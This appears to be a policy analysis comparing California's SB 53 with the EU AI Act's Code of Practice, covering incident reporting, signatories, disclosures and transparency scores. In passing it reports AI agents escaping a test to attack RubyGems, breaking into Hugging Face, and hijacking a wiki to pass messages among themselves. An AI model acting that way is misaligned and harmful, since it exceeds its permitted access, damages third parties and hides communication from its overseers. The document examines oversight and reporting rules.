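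An order to state agencies can't change the definition of a critical safety incident, because it is in the statute. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the law's yearly review of definitions covers only which models and developers count as frontier, not which incidents they must report. The Office of Emergency Services may write regulations that let companies comply by following an equivalent federal rule, but SB 53 doesn't let it lower the reporting threshold. Lowering the threshold would take a new law, and no amendment to it has become public since OpenAI asked for changes in August.

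Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report events likely to change what the government knows about risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in hacking or biology, and security failures. The Hugging Face intrusion involved all three. Many of the other losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted to Bonta would probably qualify too, and under such a rule the state would have learned of them without a subpoena.

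## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models: who signed and what they published

California officials said OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion to them. OpenAI notified the EU of the same intrusion under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The EU requires more of AI companies than California does, and the European Commission, which enforces the rules, can impose much larger fines. If a demanding legal minimum improves companies' practices anywhere, it should do so in the EU. But companies send most of the evidence to the Commission's AI Office, and the public never sees it.

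### Duties for every model, and more for the riskiest

The AI Act's basic duties apply to general-purpose models, roughly those that can do a wide range of tasks. The provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Some models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models above the compute threshold discussed earlier. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and the hardware they run on, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

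These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, so a company could ignore them during that time without immediate penalty. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model or have outsiders test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for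 a single violation.

The Commission usually talks with a company before ordering anything. The company may offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. This process is closer to how pollution officials renegotiated firms' plans than to California's system, where nobody has to approve a company's framework.

### What the Code of Practice demands

The law states the duties in general terms, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a Code of Practice that spells out how to meet them. The Code appeared on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can prove compliance by following the Code, which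 gives it less paperwork and more legal certainty.

The safety chapter requires a "state-of-the-art" framework for managing risk, which the Code defines as one that goes beyond best practice. This is an unusual legal minimum, because a company can't meet it just by copying its most careful rival, as it could under a best-practice rule. In practice, the AI Office will set the minimum by deciding which frameworks to accept.

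The Future of Life Institute explains that the Code also requires a company to set measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that its models have not reached. The company must leave a safety margin in case its tests fail to reveal everything a model can do, a model gains abilities after the test, or people get around the safeguards. Paper mills kept a margin to avoid fines, whereas the Code makes a margin part of the minimum but lets the company decide how wide it should be.

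A company must also forecast when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far, and explain its assumptions. This is a useful demand because events can prove a forecast wrong. Suppose a company gives each of four tiers a 10 percent chance of being reached within a year, and its models reach three of them. If the forecasts were sound and the tiers independent, the chance of three or more would be

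4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.37 percent

The AI Office would have good reason to distrust that company's next forecast. But unlike a bank, which can't decide whether its borrowers default, an AI company decides for itself whether a model has reached a tier. It could hide a bad forecast by rating the model too low.

The Code also requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards, unless equally safe models are available. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. None of the three American state laws goes this far, although Illinois requires an outside audit.

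The Code's slow revision schedule is a weakness. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and that signatories can decide whether to sign the new version. A developer that releases a new model every four months could release six between reviews. In the meantime, the requirement for a state-of-the-art framework may keep raising the minimum, if the AI Office uses it that way.

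### Who signed, and does refusing show anything?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

That list now has 21 full signatories, down from 28 in an earlier copy from the European Commission. Eight names have gone and one has been added. None of the eight is a leading developer, so the shorter list doesn't mean that the large companies are withdrawing.

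Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. Google signed, though it warned that the rules could slow the development of AI in Europe.

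A company that wants to spend as little as possible on compliance might sign the Code even though it is voluntary, because a company that refuses must still show that it complies with the law. According to the European Commission, it must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are good enough, for example by comparing them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Suppose the Code's extra measures cost €10 million a year, while staying outside it costs €15 million in lawyers and paperwork. A company that cares only about money would sign, and an outsider might mistake this for concern about safety.

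xAI's choice is particularly hard to explain as an attempt to do less on safety. Its voluntary policy was among the weakest in the 2025 scoring of twelve companies, and it could have rejected the safety chapter along with the other two. If xAI follows the chapter, the EU will have raised its practice well above what it had promised before. Signing alone doesn't establish that it has.

Meta's refusal to sign is more ambiguous. If Kaplan is right that the Code demands more than the law, Meta declined one way of exceeding the legal minimum, but it could still exceed it in another. Meta's explanation to the AI Office of how it complies would settle this, but it is not public.

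Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time. A company that signed for good publicity and then found the Code too expensive could withdraw and do only what the law requires, but its withdrawal would be public. None of the six leading developers that signed in full has withdrawn.

### What goes to the AI Office and what the public sees

Companies have to show the AI Office far more than they show everyone else. The table covers a company that has signed the safety chapter.

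| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | An unredacted copy within five business days of its confirmation | A summary, where publication is needed to reduce risk |
| Report on each new model | A detailed report before release | A summary, on the same condition |
| Technical documentation | A copy on request | Whatever the company chooses to publish |
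| Serious incident reports | A report, within two days for the most urgent cases | Usually only what the company or the Commission reveals |
| Training-data summary | The public version | A summary that follows the Commission's template |

OpenAI uses its statutory framework as the public summary. It published the framework about ten months after signing the Code and two months before the Commission could impose fines. We would expect this timing from a company that waited until the penalties were close. However, the AI Office had said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith while they implemented the Code, and OpenAI may have sent the office a full framework much earlier.

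The summary also gives outsiders little to check. Its risk-tier tables contain no dates, although the Code requires forecasts. The forecasts may well be in the unredacted version, where they would help the AI Office, but nobody else can use them to judge how well OpenAI predicts its own progress.

By contrast, the law requires every provider to publish a summary of its training data. Providers use the Commission's template to describe the main kinds of data and list the web domains that supplied the most text, generally the top 10 percent. This common template makes companies easier to compare than their voluntary safety frameworks do. Still, a company can fill it in correctly and leave readers with little idea of which books or articles its model was trained on.

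The Commission asked providers that had not published a summary for more transparency, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). It hasn't named them. A missing summary may be lawful if the model is old enough to qualify for the 2027 deadline, but for a newer model it would put the company below the legal minimum. The Commission still had to follow up with companies a year after the duty began, which is significant because this is the easiest duty in the Act for outsiders to check.

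### Manipulation: a danger that OpenAI had stopped tracking

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is a small test of whether the EU can make a company work on a danger it would otherwise leave aside. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangers. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would deal with it through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

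Three months later, the Code listed harmful manipulation among the risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must address. The risk then reappeared in the document OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, which defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". It does not yet estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from manipulation, though it does so for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

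The EU's rules led OpenAI to address manipulation in a document again, but there is no public evidence that they changed the company's research. The framework favors monitoring after release, which is close to what OpenAI said it would do when it dropped persuasion from its voluntary policy. On manipulation, the company appears to have described its existing practice and presented it as compliance. That would be aiming for the legal minimum, and it may not meet even that, because the Code calls for measurable tiers and the public summary has none for manipulation.

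OpenAI has a reasonable defence for not setting tiers for manipulation. A campaign to sway an election depends on thousands of fake accounts as well as on how persuasive each message is, so a laboratory test of the model could miss most of the danger, which monitoring might catch. But OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control even though it says they are mostly exploratory. Tentative tiers for manipulation would have given the AI Office something to criticise.

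The example also counts against the simple view that companies neglect whatever the law leaves out. OpenAI dropped persuasion while EU officials and outside experts were still writing the Code, and the law later pushed the company back toward covering it.

### The Commission's first questions

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes supervision before the requests as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

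*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Most of these requests may have concerned copyright. Nemko Digital's summary of Euractiv's report describes copyright requests to more than 30 companies and separate security questions to a selected group of leading developers.

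In its security questions, the Commission asked about developers' practices as well as their documents, including how they stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they monitor use after release, and what they do about evaluators' recommendations. The last question is the most likely to reveal a safety process that exists only on paper, because a company can easily hire an evaluator and ignore the advice.

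At first the Commission left some developers out of its formal requests because it was already in close dialogue with them. By October this had changed for at least two companies. Constantin (2026), summarising a Euronews report in *AI must remain under human direction*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission itself has not named the recipients.

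Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an investigation. That may be legally too strong, since The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes requests for information as a step before any formal investigation. No fine, recall or finding of a breach had become public by early December.

The Commission has been preparing for stronger measures. Rules on how it tests models and handles cases that could lead to fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October, the Commission called a special meeting of its panel of 60 independent experts to discuss models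 that had escaped control, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the title of Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The FAA had been regulating aircraft for far longer and still relied on Boeing's own employees for most of the work. If the AI Office has to rely on AI companies' employees in the same way, those companies will have a large say in what counts as compliance.

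### Three incidents and two reports

OpenAI's record of reporting incidents to the EU is mixed.

| Incident in 2026 | What OpenAI told the EU |
|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face in July | It notified the EU under the AI Act |
| Agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring | It filed a report, on a date the Commission would not give |
| Agents escaped a test in May and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes code | It filed no report |

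In the wiki case, the agents wrote about 18,000 posts over two months and used the site to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before the company confirmed this on 5 September. The law requires a company to report a serious incident without undue delay, so the missing filing date matters. OpenAI may have complied easily if it reported the incident when its leaders learned of it, but probably did not if it waited until journalists were asking questions.

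It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the wiki takeover. The Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither description well. OpenAI may therefore have reported more than it had to. California's definition of an incident has a similar gap.

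The RubyGems attack is the clearest sign of a company doing less than the legal minimum. Soares writes that the law required a report and that the Commission has acknowledged OpenAI did not submit one. The attack stayed hidden for months until outside researchers made it public on 11 September. That fits the earlier argument that companies disclose what others are likely to expose. But OpenAI may have failed to notice or understand the attack in May, in which case the missing report was a failure of monitoring rather than a decision to keep quiet.

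In all three cases the models were still in testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers that stage. Constantin reports that some argue the Act's research exemption covers testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. The Commission disagrees, saying the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement.

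OpenAI's statutory framework covers less than the Commission's reading of the AI Act requires. OpenAI applies it to released models and only "in some cases" to models in internal use, where the danger is that a model will evade human oversight. OpenAI may therefore have set its minimum below what the law requires, if the Commission is right. If the lawyers are right, a company could comply fully with the Act while running its most dangerous tests in an insecure sandbox.

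This dispute also makes it hard to tell whether companies are aiming for the minimum, because they don't yet know what the minimum is. A cautious company would follow the Commission's reading, while one that wanted to do as little as possible would follow the lawyers' reading until a court rejected it. How OpenAI and Anthropic change their testing before any ruling will be better evidence of their intentions than anything in their frameworks.

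### Did companies become less open?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly scorecard that is the best measure of openness across the industry. The scorecard has 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses, such as where it got its training data, how much computing power it used, how it tested the model, and how people use it. The researchers ask each company to submit a report, but in 2025 they gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. They then scored 13 companies and let them respond.

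The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to its 2023 level. Scores fell for most companies that the researchers assessed in both 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Signed the Code? | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | −2 |
| Anthropic | Yes | −5 |
| Google | Yes | −6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | −14 |
| Meta | No | −29 |
| Mistral | Yes | −37 |

The dates don't fit the apparent explanation for this decline, that companies were falling back to a legal minimum. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and Wan and colleagues had finished scoring by October, so most of the decline must have happened before the duties applied. The Commission also could not punish anyone until the following summer.

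Part of the decline is also due to the scorecard. Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies that submit their own reports tend to score much higher, so Mistral probably lost points because it did not submit one. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

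Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, but this is weak evidence that signing made them more open. Two signatories, IBM and Writer, sell mainly to businesses and scored very well, with IBM at 95. The group averages in the index imply that the other five signatories averaged about 36, compared with about 31 for the six companies that had not signed in full. Most of the signatories' advantage came from questions about how companies distribute their models and govern their use, such as usage policies. If the Code had caused the advantage, we would expect more of it to come from questions about training data, where the law requires a public summary. Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures.

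Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, between a few very open companies and a few very secretive ones. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. A company that reasons this way is aiming for a minimum, but that minimum is the openness needed to avoid bad publicity rather than what the law requires. Meta scored in the middle with the others even though it refused to sign the Code.

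Later editions of the index could show whether the cluster moves now that the Commission can enforce the law, and whether companies limit their effort to what the EU requires. In 2025, companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. The law now requires a public summary of training data, but no comparable publication about use or economic effects. If companies disclose more about training data but no more about the rest, the law will have improved only the disclosures it requires. If they disclose less about use and economic effects while their training-data scores rise, they will have done what carmakers did with the passenger's side.
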